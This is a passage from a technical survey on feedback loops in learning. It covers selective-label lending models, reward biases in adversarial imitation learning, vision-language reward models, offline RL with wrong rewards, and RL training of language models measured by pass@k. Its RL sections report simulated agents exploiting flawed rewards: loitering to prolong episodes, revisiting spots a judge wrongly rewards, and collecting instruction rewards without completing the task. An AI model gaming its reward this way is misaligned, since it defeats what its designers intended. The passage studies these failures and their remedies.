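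Retraining can also make a model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a one-parameter example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, but only the model changes in this example.

Every applicant in the example would repay. Nine in ten have the feature *x* = −1 and the rest have *x* = 1. The model has a parameter θ, which can lie anywhere between 0 and a limit B, and it predicts

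probability of repayment = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−θx))

The lender approves everyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%. Training chooses θ to minimise the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the lender could see all outcomes, the average loss would be

0.9 × log(1 + exp(θ)) + 0.1 × log(1 + exp(−θ))

This increases with θ over the whole allowed range, so training would set θ to 0. The model would then predict 50% for everyone, and the lender would approve everyone.

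Now suppose the lender starts with θ slightly above 0. Applicants with *x* = −1 have a predicted repayment probability just below 50%, so the lender refuses them and sees outcomes only for applicants with *x* = 1, who all repay. A higher θ always fits these data better, so the first retraining raises θ to its limit, B. With B = 5, the model predicts a 0.7% repayment probability for 90% of applicants, all of whom would repay, while its predictions for approved borrowers are almost perfect.

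The model in this example is unusually crude. It cannot represent everybody repaying, whereas a model with a separate parameter for the overall repayment rate could. The example therefore shows how badly retraining can go wrong but gives little evidence about typical cases. In a more realistic lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, retraining on accepted applicants ended further from the full-information solution than their own method did, and reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference.

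### Randomised acceptance and weights

If the lender approved every application with probability one half, its data would have the same mix as the applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues reject this as too costly for a lender and unethical for a court, which would be releasing defendants by coin flip. They prove that the lender only needs to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. It can then estimate from its own data how any other rule would perform, and can get as close as it likes to the best rule.

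The best rule is usually a hard cut-off. The lender approaches it by approving everyone above the cut-off and a shrinking fraction of those below. Kilbertus and colleagues also propose a version that approves everyone the current model expects to repay and randomises only among the others, since turning away a promising applicant as an experiment seems wasteful.

The lender dropped the 80% group after three repayments out of five. If it approves a random 5% of the next 1,000 applicants from that group, it makes 50 new loans, and the group's repayment record then has about a 94% chance of being 70% or better. In a group that really repays 60% of the time, the same 50 loans lose 5 points on average.

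When applicants are approved at random but with unequal chances, groups with a low chance are underrepresented in the data. *Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects this by dividing each result by its probability of approval. Suppose 500 salaried applicants all get loans and 500 freelancers each have a 10% chance. The lender sees results for about 50 freelancers and counts each of them ten times, which recovers the original mix.

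The weights correct the proportions but can't add information. With 50 loans to a group that repays 80% of the time, the estimated repayment rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A 1% chance of approval would yield about five loans and a standard error of 18 points, which is too large to distinguish 80% from the break-even rate.

The lender also has to know the probability of approval, and the file has to contain everything that affected both approval and repayment. Kilbertus and colleagues assume this. If loan officers favoured freelancers who interviewed well but didn't record it, the approved freelancers would be better risks than the rest, and counting each one ten times would multiply the error. With a hard cut-off, the weights are undefined for applicants below it, because their probability of approval is zero. Valdrighi and colleagues tested a doubly robust estimator,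 which combines weights with a model of the outcomes, on a simulated lender with a hard cut-off. The estimator diverged, and they suggest that the cut-off violated its assumptions.

### Corrections without random acceptance

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method for lenders that insist on a cut-off. For each refused applicant, it computes a range of possible repayment rates and trains the model against a pessimistic estimate of the loss over that range. To get the range, it assumes that similar applicants repay at similar rates, with a constant L limiting how fast the rate can change with the distance between applicants. If L is 0.15 and an accepted applicant one unit away has a 75% probability of repaying, the refused applicant's probability is between 60% and 90%. If the accepted applicant is two units away, the range is 45% to 100%.

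They prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the solution that a lender with full information would reach. In their simulation, it came closer to that solution than the other methods they compared. But the guarantee requires a correct L, and a lender with a cut-off can't determine L from its accepted applicants alone. In one test they estimated L from a small set of randomly accepted applicants, so the method still relied on some random acceptance. Using half the correct value of L brought the model closer to the target (0.159 against 0.212 with the correct value), though the guarantee may no longer hold.

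Several decision-makers of differing leniency can partly substitute for randomisation. Suppose a bank assigns applications at random to two officers. The strict officer approves 60%, of whom 84% repay, and the lenient one approves 90%, of whom 78% repay. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, the additional 30% of applicants repay at a rate of

(0.90 × 0.78 − 0.60 × 0.84) ÷ 0.30 = 0.66

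This is below 70%, so the strict officer was right to refuse them as a group. The calculation fails if the two officers rank applicants differently, because some of the lenient officer's additional approvals then replace people the strict one would have approved. Nobody learns anything about the 10% whom both officers refuse.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova instead use the consistency of experts. As *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* summarises it, their method fills in missing outcomes where human decision-makers are highly confident. If experienced officers nearly always refuse a certain kind of applicant, the model treats those applicants as defaults. This works if the officers agree because they are right, but if they all learned the same prejudice against freelancers, the method adds thousands of invented defaults to the data. The records don't show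 why the officers agree, so the method is most doubtful where one-sided feedback has operated longest.

Sometimes no correction is necessary because the applicants are varied enough. Harris and colleagues cite results on bandits showing that a learner that always takes the apparently best option can do well if its cases are diverse enough. For example, a freelancer with an exceptional credit history may get a loan even from a lender that marks freelancers down, and how that loan turns out is evidence about freelancers. This assumes that what the lender learns from exceptional cases carries over to ordinary ones, and it doesn't work if the lender rejects every freelancer.

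Applicants may also change their files to get a yes, and Harris and colleagues study how this interacts with one-sided feedback. One of their algorithms learns only from files that are certain to be unaltered. The upper bound on its shortfall grows with the square root of the number of applicants, multiplied by a factor of about (1 − δ)⁻ᵈ, where *d* here is the number of features and δ measures how far applicants can alter them. With ten features and δ = 0.5, the factor is about 1,000. For a million applicants, the bound is then roughly a million, leaving out constants and logarithms, which is too large to guarantee anything. Their alternative approves everyone for an initial period, when nobody has a reason to alter a file, and then applies what it learned. This reduces the bound to about 100,000.

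### Who pays for exploration

A lender that experiments pays for the additional defaults, and borrowers who default may be harmed too. In the lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, credit scores fall for people with less than a 50% chance of repaying, and fall further for those the model rates more favourably. In the bail example, a mistaken release can also harm the victim of a new crime, who had no say in the experiment. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that some exploring policies will be unacceptable to society, and say that criminal justice needs a more general discussion of the ethics of random decisions.

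Refusing a group without trial also harms the applicants who would have repaid, later applicants like them and the lender, but the lender's accounts never show this harm. Suppose that only one in twenty of the groups a lender refuses would repay 80% of the time, and the other nineteen would repay 60% of the time. Giving each group 50 random loans loses 19 × 5 = 95 points on the bad groups. Finding the good group gains 100 points for every thousand of its later applicants, so the lender recovers the loss after about 950 of them. If the nineteen bad groups repay only 30% of the time, the loss is 380 points and the lender needs almost 4,000 later applicants to recover it.

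This reply seems strong for loans, where the lender bears much of the loss and can limit it by keeping the trial loans small. It is weaker for bail, because one violent crime may outweigh a great many needless detentions, and the people harmed are not the ones who benefit from what the court learns. Even in lending, people who default in a trial are harmed so that later applicants can get loans. Valdrighi and colleagues leave the harm to society from using worse models to gather data to future work.

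## Experiments with simulated agents

A simulated agent's mistakes harm nobody, so researchers can let it fail thousands of times. The tasks are small, such as crossing a grid of squares, playing an old video game or making a jointed figure walk.

### Copying lucky successes

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 5, and a gamble, which gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. The agent tries each action in 500 *episodes*, or complete attempts at the task, and its designer keeps the episodes with the highest reward as examples to imitate. About 50 episodes have a reward of 10, and all of them are gambles. An agent that imitates only those episodes always gambles, so it averages 1 instead of the 5 it would get from the safe action.

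Unlike lock-in, this error doesn't depend on what an agent happens to draw early in a run. More data makes it more certain, because the top results of a million episodes would also all be gambles. The filter has changed the goal, so an agent that copies the 10s maximises its chance of getting a 10, and gambling is the right way to do that.

The same thing can happen to *return-conditioned* agents, which learn from all episodes but take the desired total reward as an input. If the designer asks for 5, the agent takes the safe action, because every 5 in its records came from that action. If the designer asks for 10, the agent gambles and averages 1. One correction is to label each action with its average reward (5 for the safe action, 1 for the gamble) and ask for the highest label. This is harder in longer tasks, where the designer has to average out luck without also averaging over different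 choices the agent made later.

Another correction is to copy every episode in proportion to its reward. The 500 safe episodes then have a total weight of 2,500 and the 50 lucky gambles a total weight of 500, so the new policy chooses the safe action five times in six. If the agent keeps gathering new data with its latest policy and repeating the procedure, the odds in favour of the safe action rise from 5:1 to 25:1, then 125:1.

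*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that this weighting is equivalent to imitating successes if the designer labels each outcome a success with a probability equal to its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A safe episode then counts as a success half the time and a gamble one time in ten. So an agent can learn well from successes alone, but counting only the best result as a success discards information it needs.

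### Borrowing successes from other tasks

Eysenbach and colleagues mainly study a different error, which doesn't require luck and arises when an agent learns several tasks at once. Such an agent can reuse its failures. If it aimed for the left door but reached the right one, the episode becomes an example of how to reach the right door. Developers like this approach because it turns reinforcement learning into plain imitation and needs no separate reward function.

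After such training, the probability of an action for a given task is proportional to

(chance that the action leads to the desired outcome) × (how often the agent takes the action across all its tasks)

The first factor is what the designer wants. The second imports habits from the other tasks.

One test has three tasks and three actions, and each task has a different best action. On one task, action 1 succeeds with a probability of 0.3 and action 3 with a probability of 0.4. Suppose the agent faces the tasks equally often and already takes the best action on each, so that it takes each action a third of the time overall. After it retrains on its pooled records, it takes action 3 on this task only 0.4 ÷ (0.3 + 0.4), or 57%, of the time, when it should always take it. Its success rate on the task falls from 40% to about 36%. If there were only two tasks and the agent spent nine episodes in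 ten on the one that needs action 1, it would take action 3 on the other task only 13% of the time after retraining.

Retraining can therefore damage an agent that was already perfect, and neither more data nor a larger network would help. In the experiment, repeated training produced the best policy for one task but made the policies for the other two worse than they were at the start.

The proposed remedy is to train a second model that learns how often the agent takes each action across all tasks. The agent divides by that frequency and multiplies by its existing policy for the current task. In the example, this leaves the perfect policy unchanged. If an agent started with even odds between actions 1 and 3, the odds of action 3 would grow by a third each round, and the agent would choose it 95% of the time after ten rounds.

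Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a version of this remedy approaches the best policy, but the proof needs a strict filter. The agent may borrow an episode from another task only if its policies for the two tasks would have produced that episode with nearly equal probability, to within a fraction ε. With a *discount* of 0.99, meaning that each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the final shortfall is at most

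2 × 0.99 × ε ÷ 0.01² = 19,800 × ε

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.005. A filter that strict would discard most borrowed episodes. The experiments used no filter and kept every borrowed episode, so the guarantee doesn't cover their results.

Those results were good even where the theory predicts trouble. In a navigation task with two goals, one nine times as common as the other, ordinary training found a near-optimal route only to the common goal, while the corrected version found both routes. On five standard tasks, such as opening a door, the correction improved the median score by a negligible 3%. The median gain was 149% when the experimenters skewed the actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the goals. Ordinary training seems fine when the data are balanced, as they are in most benchmarks,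 but a robot at work would probably get some requests far more often than others.

A designer who cares about only one outcome can avoid the problem more simply by gathering data only while the agent is aiming for that outcome. Designers also have to decide whether every episode must count as a success at some task. Labelling some episodes as failures at every task hurt performance when data were scarce but improved it when data were plentiful.

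### When finishing costs reward

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged in a bandit, but not when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, because the agent collects the constant at every step.

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that loiters forever for a reward of 0.2 per step gets a return of 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20. An agent that finishes the task in ten steps, with a reward of 1 per step, gets about 9.6. The higher return from loitering leads to *survival bias*, the tendency to prolong an episode to collect more reward. If the reward is −1 per step instead, finishing in ten steps gives a return of about −9.6, while walking into lava after three steps gives about −3. This leads to *termination bias*, the tendency to end an episode by any available means.

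The problem is easy to miss in *adversarial imitation learning*, where nobody writes the reward by hand. A classifier called the discriminator sees steps taken by an expert and steps taken by the agent, and learns to estimate the probability D that a given step came from the expert. The designer then converts D into a reward. Three common formulas are:

| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
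|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative: log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Neutral: log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three give more reward for steps that look more like the expert's, so they would favour the same action in a single decision, but they can favour opposite behaviour over a whole episode.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analyse this bias for a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert step and zero for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and receive R once more, or it can loop forever, making a wrong move and then correcting it, and receive R every second step. The loop has the higher discounted return whenever the discount factor is above 0.618, regardless of the route's length. At 0.99, the loop's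 return is about 50R.

With the neutral formula, each wrong move subtracts R from the agent's total. The same back-and-forth adds up to about −R/2, so the agent does better by finishing. But this depends on there being one wrong move for each right one. If a single wrong move sent the agent back three squares, it would collect three positive rewards on the way back for every negative one, and looping would again be worthwhile.

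Kostrikov and colleagues proposed an earlier remedy, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, in 2018. Jena and colleagues attribute both biases to the agent implicitly receiving zero reward forever once an episode ends, which is worse than a positive reward but better than a negative one. The remedy adds an artificial state that the agent enters at the end of every episode. It also learns a reward for that state. If the reward is 1 per step, an agent that finishes the task in ten steps continues to receive reward and collects 100 in total, more than the 20 it would collect by loitering. But an agent that walks into lava enters the same state and collects nearly as much.

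### Eleven tasks compared

Jena and colleagues tested the formulas on five small grid tasks. Two end only when the agent reaches the goal, while the other three can also end in failure, for example when the agent opens a door of the wrong colour. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), Wang ran a similar comparison on six simulated bodies, most of them learning to walk or run. The table gives success rates for the grid tasks and scores for the bodies, where a score of 1 is roughly the expert's level.

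| Task | What can end an episode early | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Goal | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | Goal | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | Any of four doors | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| RedBlueDoors | Blue door, even if opened too soon | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| DistShift | Goal or lava | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Ant | Fall | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | Fall | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
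| Walker2d | Fall | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | Fall or end of the course | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | Nothing | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | Nothing | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Differences in how episodes end explain the apparent contradiction between the two studies. In the grid tasks, agents given positive rewards loitered until time ran out. In tasks where a fall ends the episode, positive rewards encouraged the agent to stay upright, which was most of what it had to learn, and negative rewards failed. In tasks where nothing ends the episode early, the sign of the reward made almost no difference, as expected from the constant-shift argument.

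The sign of the reward can be enough for an agent to solve a task, even without a discriminator. Jena and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed penalty of 0.69 a step, which carried no information about the expert. These agents solved the Empty task every time and DistShift 65% of the time, because the quickest way to stop the penalty was often to reach the goal. They never solved RedBlueDoors, where the quickest way to stop the penalty is to open the blue door first. A designer who looked only at the Empty task might conclude that the agent had learned from the expert.

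The evidence that the neutral reward works better than the negative one in the grid tasks is weaker. Each success rate comes from 60 recorded episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. In GoToDoor, the gap between 0.93 and 0.97 is about two episodes. The gap is wider in DistShift, but it still comes from only three training runs. Discriminator-Actor-Critic scored 0.26, 0.70 and 0.76 on the three tasks that can end in failure. These scores fit the objection about lava, but they come from a rival group's version of the method, which used a different kind of learning algorithm from the original.

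The supposedly unbiased neutral reward probably failed on the walking tasks because a beginner's clumsy movements are easy to tell from an expert's. If D is about 0.1 at first, the neutral reward is about −2.2 at every step, almost the same as the negative reward, and falling over is the quickest way to stop the penalties. The neutral reward is unbiased only after the agent has started to resemble the expert. The learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, Wang got good results from the neutral reward after replacing PPO with TD3, while the negative reward failed with every algorithm.

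Even in walking tasks, a reward that is always positive can fail. Wang also tried a reward of e to the power D, which ranges from 1 to about 2.7. It failed on Ant and scored only 0.24 on Walker2d, whereas using D itself as the reward worked on all six tasks. The exponential formula gives at least 1 per step for any movement, so an agent that merely stays upright gets more than a third of the maximum. Wang suspects that this harms early learning.

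Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people think. The six tasks support this only weakly, because in most of them a longer episode either indicates good performance or cannot occur. A designer could predict most of the results in the table from what ends an episode and whether that ending is desirable.

### Rewards given in error

A reward can have the right sign but be given for the wrong behaviour. This is a particular risk when a *vision-language model*, which processes images and text together, judges whether an agent has followed an instruction. The model converts the agent's recent video frames into one list of numbers and the instruction into another, and the reward depends on how similar the two lists are.

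Intermediate rewards are attractive because they break up a long search. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, point out that an agent without them moves more or less at random, and that a random walk needs about *n*² steps to get *n* steps away. Covering a distance of 100 therefore takes about 10,000 steps, but dividing it into ten stages of 10, with a reward after each, reduces the total to about 1,000.

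But similarity is a poor measure of success. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" are nearly the same sentence but have different meanings. When Huang and colleagues played a video backwards, added "do not" to an instruction or swapped the order of two steps, the similarity scores stayed high. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with very rare rewards, agents collected reward for falling off cliffs.

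Adding either of two such vision-language reward systems to plain PPO lowered agents' scores in a grid task that requires touching objects in order, from 24.9 to 12.4 or 19.4. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations instead, with no instructions, raised the score to 55.5. The vision-language rewards also lowered scores in Crafter, a survival game, probably partly because a fixed list of instructions suits that game badly. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the differences from plain PPO were tiny.

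In Crafter, one of the judging models had a precision of 98% on test examples, meaning that only 2% of the behaviour it approved was wrong, yet the agent trained with it still did badly. The test examples came from the same source as the training data, largely expert play, while a learning agent reaches situations that an expert would not. Once the agent finds a situation where the model wrongly rewards it, it can earn more reward by returning there. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence that a reward will be reliable when an agent is trying to maximise it.

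### Whether false rewards do more harm than missing ones

Huang and colleagues argue that *false positives* (rewards for behaviour that doesn't follow the instruction) do more harm than *false negatives* (missing rewards for behaviour that does). They tested this in *Montezuma's Revenge* with an artificial judge that could read the agent's true position from the game. One version of the judge left out x% of the deserved rewards. The other gave all of them but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map, and this did more harm.

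The two versions contain different amounts of error, however. Suppose the map has 1,000 places and ten subgoals, each worth 1. At 20%, the first version removes two rewards, worth 2 in total. The second adds 200 rewards, worth 20 in total, which is twice as much as all the real ones combined.

A second experiment used three rooms of the game and measured how often agents got out through the right door:

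| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No instruction reward, no exploration bonus | 0% |
| Perfect instruction reward, no exploration bonus | 100% |
| No instruction reward, with exploration bonus | 100% |
| Perfect instruction reward, with exploration bonus | 100% |
| Reward also paid near each target, with exploration bonus | 73.3% |
| Reward paid for instructions in any order, with exploration bonus | 16.7% |

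Huang and colleagues treat the third row as the extreme case of false negatives, since the agent never gets an instruction reward. Comparing it with the last two rows shows that false positives are clearly worse than false negatives. In the final row, agents kept collecting the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without having fetched the key.

In the first two rows, however, where the agent had no exploration bonus, removing the instruction reward reduced success from 100% to 0%. Missing rewards did no harm in the third row because the bonus gave the agent another reason to explore. Nobody tested false rewards without the bonus, so these experiments showed false positives doing more harm only for agents that had another way of finding the goal.

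Their theoretical argument gives an upper limit on how far the agent can fall short when the reward underestimates progress, but no comparable limit when the reward overestimates it. False positives could therefore cause great harm, but the argument doesn't prove that they usually cause more harm than false negatives.

There is still good reason to expect false rewards to persist, because the agent's own experience can't contradict them. Each time the agent returns to the same place, it receives the reward again, which confirms the error. This is nearly the reverse of the lending case, where defaults correct mistaken acceptances, but mistaken refusals last because the lender's experience can't contradict them.

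Huang and colleagues propose a remedy that makes rewards harder to earn. The agent receives a reward only once per instruction, and only when the score from the model that judges success exceeds a threshold that about 90% of genuine successes would pass. The reward is also reduced by how often the model has been approving that instruction. If the model has been approving "climb the ladder" 40% of the time, the reward for climbing the ladder drops from 1 to 0.6.

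In the grid task this raised one system's score from 12.4 to 37.5. Adding the exploration bonus raised it to 57.7, barely above the 55.5 from the bonus alone. The combination scored much higher than the bonus alone in *Montezuma's Revenge* (0.267 against 0.174) but much lower in Crafter (11.0 against 19.7), partly because an agent in Crafter has to drink water repeatedly and the subtraction penalises repetition. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, chosen for very rare rewards and long sequences of steps, may exaggerate the harm from false positives. Rewarding a partly correct attempt can help an agent explore.

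### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

All these agents gathered their own experience, whereas in *offline* reinforcement learning the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that offline agents can behave well even when the reward is completely wrong. The researchers trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Some agents learned from the true reward, and others from a reward that was always zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed.

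On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on wrong rewards often did better than the policy that produced the records. In a few cases they beat agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

The explanation starts with *pessimism*, which means that offline algorithms usually assume the worst about actions and situations missing from their records, because they can't check. If rewards can be as low as −1 and the discount is 0.99, the worst possible future is worth −100. If reversing the sign makes each hop worth −0.5, hopping forever is worth −50. For the wrong-reward tests, Li and colleagues removed the final transition into a fall from the Hopper and Walker2d records. A path towards a fall therefore leads out of the data, and continuing to hop is the better choice for a fully pessimistic agent because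 it values what lies beyond the data at −100.

An ordinary agent with the same negative reward would fall over at once, because it would value the end of the episode at zero, which is better than collecting more negative reward. The agents in Wang's experiments probably did the same. The wrong reward does little damage here because the pessimistic agent expects something worse outside its data. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a *survival instinct*, and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were maximising the reward it was given while never leaving the data.

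Pessimism alone isn't enough, because staying within the data must also produce good behaviour. The Hopper records included many bad runs, but those were short because a fall ended them, while the good runs were long. An agent that looked for a path it could follow indefinitely within the data therefore ended up hopping well.

HalfCheetah serves as a control because every run in its records lasts 1,000 steps, so a run's length doesn't indicate its quality. Agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than plain imitation of the records. When the records came from expert policies, that was enough to reach the expert's level, because any path that stays within such data is a good one. Agents also did worse on Hopper and Walker2d records that mixed many policies, because these contained many ways to survive and only some were good. Among the algorithms, CQL, a popular method,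 failed almost completely on Walker2d with wrong rewards, while ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic, did much better.

In 15 robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button, ATAC and PSPI trained with wrong rewards generally matched or beat plain imitation. The data treat a successful run as one that could continue forever at the goal, while a failed run stops at 500 steps. A preference for long runs can therefore favour success, even though the better runs are actually the short ones. The result depends on this way of recording success and failure, and a different convention could remove it.

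Li and colleagues tested safety separately by deleting every unsafe transition from a set of records and running ordinary offline algorithms on what remained. On most tasks, the agents were about as safe and successful as those from the best specialised methods. This shows that filtered data can replace an explicit safety rule. The test kept the true reward, so the evidence about wrong rewards comes from the other experiments. Li and colleagues describe the safety results as preliminary, and agents still behaved unsafely on the family of tasks that involves moving in a circle.

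Broad coverage in the records therefore helps when the reward is right, because the agent can find better behaviour in them, but it also gives an agent with a wrong reward more bad behaviour to choose from. A pessimistic agent trained on the records of the lender that never tried freelancers would still assume the worst about freelancers, whatever reward the designer chose. Li and colleagues themselves warn that offline agents can inherit racial and gender biases from their data and that relabelling the rewards won't easily remove them.

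## Experiments with language models on the range of solutions

A language model answering a maths question faces something like a bandit problem with an enormous number of options, one for each text it could write. Unlike the agents in the grid tasks, it has already been pretrained, so it gives some probability to many different correct solutions. Researchers can therefore ask how many of these solutions the model still produces after further training, as well as whether it becomes more accurate.

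### Rewards that a program can check

Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution, and the whole text receives a reward of +1 if they match and −1 (or 0) if they don't. This avoids both grading by hand and using a learned reward model whose errors the model could exploit. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so muddled reasoning that happens to end on the right number is rewarded more than a sound argument with a slip in the last line.

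GRPO, one of the standard algorithms, samples a group of answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. If six are right, each right answer counts as +0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the problem has no effect on the model.

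Every such update is the sum of a part from the right answers and a part from the wrong answers, so an experimenter can remove either one and observe the effect. Training on right answers alone (correct-only training) is pure success-only reinforcement. Incorrect-only training rewards nothing and just makes the model's mistakes less likely.

### What pass@k measures

Accuracy on a single attempt is a poor measure of a model's range. Suppose one model always solves 75% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 75% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both score 75% with one attempt. With four attempts per problem, the first model still solves 75% and the second solves 99.6%.

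Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample *n* answers to a problem, count the number *c* that are right, and compute the chance that a random selection of *k* would include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If four of 256 answers are right, the result is 1.6% for *k* = 1, 69% for *k* = 64 and 100% for *k* = 256. The result for a large *k* therefore shows whether the model still has an appreciable probability of giving a right answer, so it is a reasonable measure of coverage.

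Pass@*k* measures the range of solutions only indirectly. A model that used to produce two proofs of a theorem and now produces only one has the same pass@*k* on that theorem at large *k*. Losing an approach lowers the score only on problems where the remaining approach fails.

The usefulness of a high pass@k depends on the application. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can pick out the one valid proof from 256 attempts. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually reads only one answer, so pass@1 is the better guide for chatbots.

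### Training on one kind of answer

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. One copy learned only from its right answers, another only from its wrong ones, and others from both through GRPO or PPO. Each copy then wrote 256 answers to every MATH test problem. The table gives pass@k on these test problems, in per cent.

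| Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct-only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Incorrect-only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 96.3 |

Correct-only training raised single-attempt accuracy by 11 points but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by nearly 6 points. The untrained model solved more problems with 16 attempts than the correct-only model did with 256. Incorrect-only training never rewarded a right answer, yet it raised single-attempt accuracy slightly more than correct-only training did, and it did not lower the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

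Zhu and colleagues write that correct-only training falls below the untrained model when *k* exceeds 8, but their results vary by benchmark. On MATH, it is already behind at *k* = 4. On AMC23, a set of American school competition problems, it falls behind at *k* = 8 and stays behind. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, it is behind at *k* = 16 and 32, slightly ahead at 64 and 128, and behind again at 256.

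The AIME results are weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems. At *k* = 256, the untrained model solved 14, the correct-only model 13 and the incorrect-only model 16. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, they solved 40, 37 and 40, respectively.

Lucky guesses are also a problem on AIME. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time, or on roughly seven of the 30 problems. A model's guesses aren't uniformly random, but pass@k credits any text that ends with the right number. A low-entropy model makes fewer different guesses, so some of the coverage lost in training could come from fewer lucky guesses. Many MATH answers are fractions or algebraic expressions, which are harder to guess, and the test set is much larger. The drop on MATH from 96.9 to 91.2 is therefore the best evidence in the experiment that correct-only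 training removes real solutions.

The change in entropy was consistent with the pass@k results. On test problems, entropy dropped quickly under correct-only training, stayed near the untrained model's level under incorrect-only training, and declined gradually under PPO and GRPO. The correct-only model had the most training problems on which all eight answers were right, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have chosen the model with the narrowest range of solutions.

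Zhu and colleagues used the second model, Qwen3-4B, to test whether training can bring out an ability that a model certainly has. In its "thinking" mode, Qwen3-4B solves 94.5% of MATH problems at the first attempt. They trained it with that mode switched off. Incorrect-only training raised its pass@1 to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, so both almost fully recovered the ability. Correct-only training brought no improvement and made pass@k clearly worse on MATH and AMC23. It strengthened whatever the model already did most often, which with thinking switched off was not its best reasoning.

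### Why the two halves differ

These differences are larger than the average update would suggest, since rewards alone and penalties alone have the same expected effect under the log-probability rule. The training runs divide the probability of each *token* (the word or word fragment the model produces at each step) by that probability's value before the update, so the first update on each batch follows the rule almost exactly. Most of the gap must therefore come from how training departs from the average update.

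Small samples are one likely reason the range of solutions narrows. A right solution with a probability of 1% has only about an 8% chance of appearing among eight answers. When it doesn't appear, rewarding any other right answer lowers its probability, and the model may never produce it again in that training run. Penalising a wrong answer always raises the rare solution's probability.

Zhu and colleagues give another reason why penalties do little damage to what the model already does well. A wrong answer consists mostly of ordinary words and correct grammar, but the penalty on each token shrinks in proportion to (1 − its probability), so a token with a probability of 99% gets only a fiftieth of the penalty that a 50% token gets. The update therefore mainly affects the points where the model was uncertain. An entropy bonus lacks this protection because it makes likely tokens less likely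 and implausible ones more likely, based on their probability alone.

The model trained only on incorrect answers performed noticeably worse after hundreds of updates. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained on both correct and incorrect answers but multiplied the reward for correct ones by 0.1, and this version didn't show the decline. On MATH, it equalled PPO's 76.6% at one attempt and reached 96.7% at 256. On AIME, it solved 17 of the 30 problems at 256 attempts, the most of any method, but on AMC23 it missed one problem that the untrained model had solved. Zhu and colleagues report no other weight, so these results don't show that 0.1 is the best one.

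### When either half alone does harm

A later experiment had less favourable results for penalties. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of one-sided training on three models, using a different set of maths problems. They compared both with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that learns from both right and wrong answers.

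Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from the earlier experiment, again improved when trained on only correct or only incorrect responses, though less than when trained on both. Training on incorrect responses alone only matched DAPO at pass@32. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, training on either type alone made performance worse, increasingly so as training continued.

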